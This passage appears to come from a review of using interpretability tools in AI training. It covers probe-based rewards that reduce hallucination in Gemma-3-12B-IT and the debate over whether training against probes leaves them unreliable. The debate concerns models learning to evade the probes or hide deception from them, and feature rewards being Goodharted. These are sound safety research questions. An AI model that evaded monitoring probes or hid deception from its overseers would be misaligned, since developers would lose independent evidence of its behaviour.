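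Researchers can also use a probe to supply the reward in reinforcement learning. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) did this to reduce hallucination in Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT. Checking every factual claim in a long answer normally requires a large model with web search. A probe uses much less compute, and the model's activations may contain signs of uncertainty that its answers don't express.

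The researchers first had Gemini 2.5 Pro check claims in the model's answers, and trained probes to reproduce its verdicts. Training then worked as follows:

1. One probe finds factual claims in an answer, and another estimates how likely each claim is to be false.
2. When a claim looks doubtful, the model chooses whether to keep, retract or correct it, and writes a response.
3. Two more probes score retractions and corrections. They read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the response.
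4. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely. The reward also depends on whether the text is readable and relevant.

Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800. The researchers estimate that rewards from Gemini with web search would have cost about $344,000.

The complete system produced 58 per cent fewer hallucinations than the original model. Training the weights accounted for 10 percentage points of this, which is the reduction the trained model achieved without the probes. Another 35 points came from inserting retractions and corrections into each answer as the model wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more careful. The remaining 13 points came from claims that the retractions and corrections put right. Even the original model hallucinated roughly 30 per cent less when it had the same monitoring and inserted its own retractions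 and corrections.

The trained model made almost as many factual claims per answer as the original (63.4 compared with 63.6), so it had not simply started giving less information. Its scores on nine of ten standard tests stayed within one percentage point of the original's, and its score on the tenth, a general knowledge test, fell by two points. One weakness is that Gemini both provided the labels for the probes and graded the final evaluation, although the researchers also checked samples by hand.

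A feature that people can interpret isn't always a useful reward. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* studies a model that controls a robot. Some of the model's autoencoder features were associated with success, but using a program to pick actions that scored much higher on them did not make the robot succeed more often.

### Traits, features and circuits

Most of this evidence concerns traits and outputs. Researchers counted false claims, flattering answers or harmful requests that succeeded, usually with another language model as the judge. If a model flatters less after training, its circuit for flattery may have disappeared, or the circuit may be intact but active only after certain prompts. The inoculation results suggest that circuits often remain intact in this way.

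Ustaomeroglu and Qu came closest to following a mechanism. They chose features they had shown to control the misalignment, limited those features during training, and used activation patching to find where in the network the misalignment returned. Their method identifies some of the parts involved but not how they work together. *Learning from Negative Examples* expands the acronym CAFT as "Circuit Ablation Fine-Tuning", but its test removed a few features without tracing a circuit. Prasad and colleagues describe the mechanisms behind their results as elusive. Goodfire says it can rewire small circuits, but its essay gives no example.

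No one has yet shown that any of these methods replaces one circuit with another in a language model. To show this, researchers would have to trace the circuit behind a behaviour in an ordinary fine-tuned model and in one trained with the intervention, then test each description with ablations.

### Should interpretability stay out of training?

Some safety researchers think developers should not use interpretability tools in training and should reserve them for checking finished models, especially for deception that a model's answers don't reveal. Their main reason is that training against a probe can make the probe unreliable. If the probe then detects no problem, the developer can't tell whether the problem is gone or the probe can no longer detect it. The SoLU models showed a milder form of this ambiguity, since more neurons looked readable while other features became harder to find.

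The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky made this argument in 2022, and in 2025 the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called training on interpretability "The Most Forbidden Technique". *goodfire and training on interpretability*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, applies the objection to Goodfire. The post acknowledges that choosing between parts of a gradient differs from penalising bad thoughts, but leaves open whether that difference makes the method safe.

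Goodfire replies that the risk depends on how a developer uses the probe. In the hallucination experiment, the reward probes read a frozen copy of the model, and they ranked responses about equally well when the researchers later ran them on the trained model. Prasad and colleagues conclude that the model found it easier to learn the intended behaviour than to evade the probe, but they warn that this could change with more training. This is evidence against the claim that such training always ruins a probe, but it comes from one model and one behaviour. A model may be under much more pressure to hide deception than to hide an uncertain fact.

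In *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, Byrnes (2026) accepts the critics' premise for language models. He defends the method only for a different kind of system, modelled on the human brain, which keeps beliefs and desires in separate parts. The reward would directly change only the desires, not the beliefs that the tool reads. Byrnes compares this to compassion, which people can feel for a distant friend because they believe the friend is suffering. He later added a footnote conceding that the reward could still undermine the tool indirectly. Language models have no such division, although a commenter suggested that gradient routing might help create one.

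Nanda regards it as an open empirical question whether training on interpretability tools makes them unreliable. All training uses an imperfect measure of what the developer wants, and he sees no reason in principle to allow measures based on behaviour but forbid those based on activations. Training that damages one kind of probe may also leave other interpretability tools working. Critics answer that a developer who trains only on behaviour can still look inside the model for the causes of that behaviour, while one who has trained on the internals may have no independent evidence left.

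The critics also assume that interpretability will make a good test. Nanda says this isn't settled, since he knows of no lie detector for language models that he trusts. Goodfire accepts that an independent test is valuable and suggests different tools for training and testing. Training needs tools that use little compute, such as sparse autoencoders. A developer tests a finished model far less often, so the test could use slower tools, including AI agents that investigate the model at length. The two sets of tools would not be fully independent, because many interpretability methods share assumptions about how networks represent features. Goodfire calls the plan hypothetical and says it would need extensive testing before anyone used it to train a leading model.

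Nanda and others also disagree about what AI companies would do with the research. Nanda expects the leading companies to be slow to use activations in training, because their systems are complicated and mistakes are expensive. Others think an engineer could add a probe-based reward within days. They worry that a company would adopt any method that seemed to stop a model from cheating unless someone had already proved that it made the model harder to inspect. They think the company should have to show that the cheating has stopped, using a detector that played no part in training. Nanda thinks researchers should study these methods now to find out which tools they damage.
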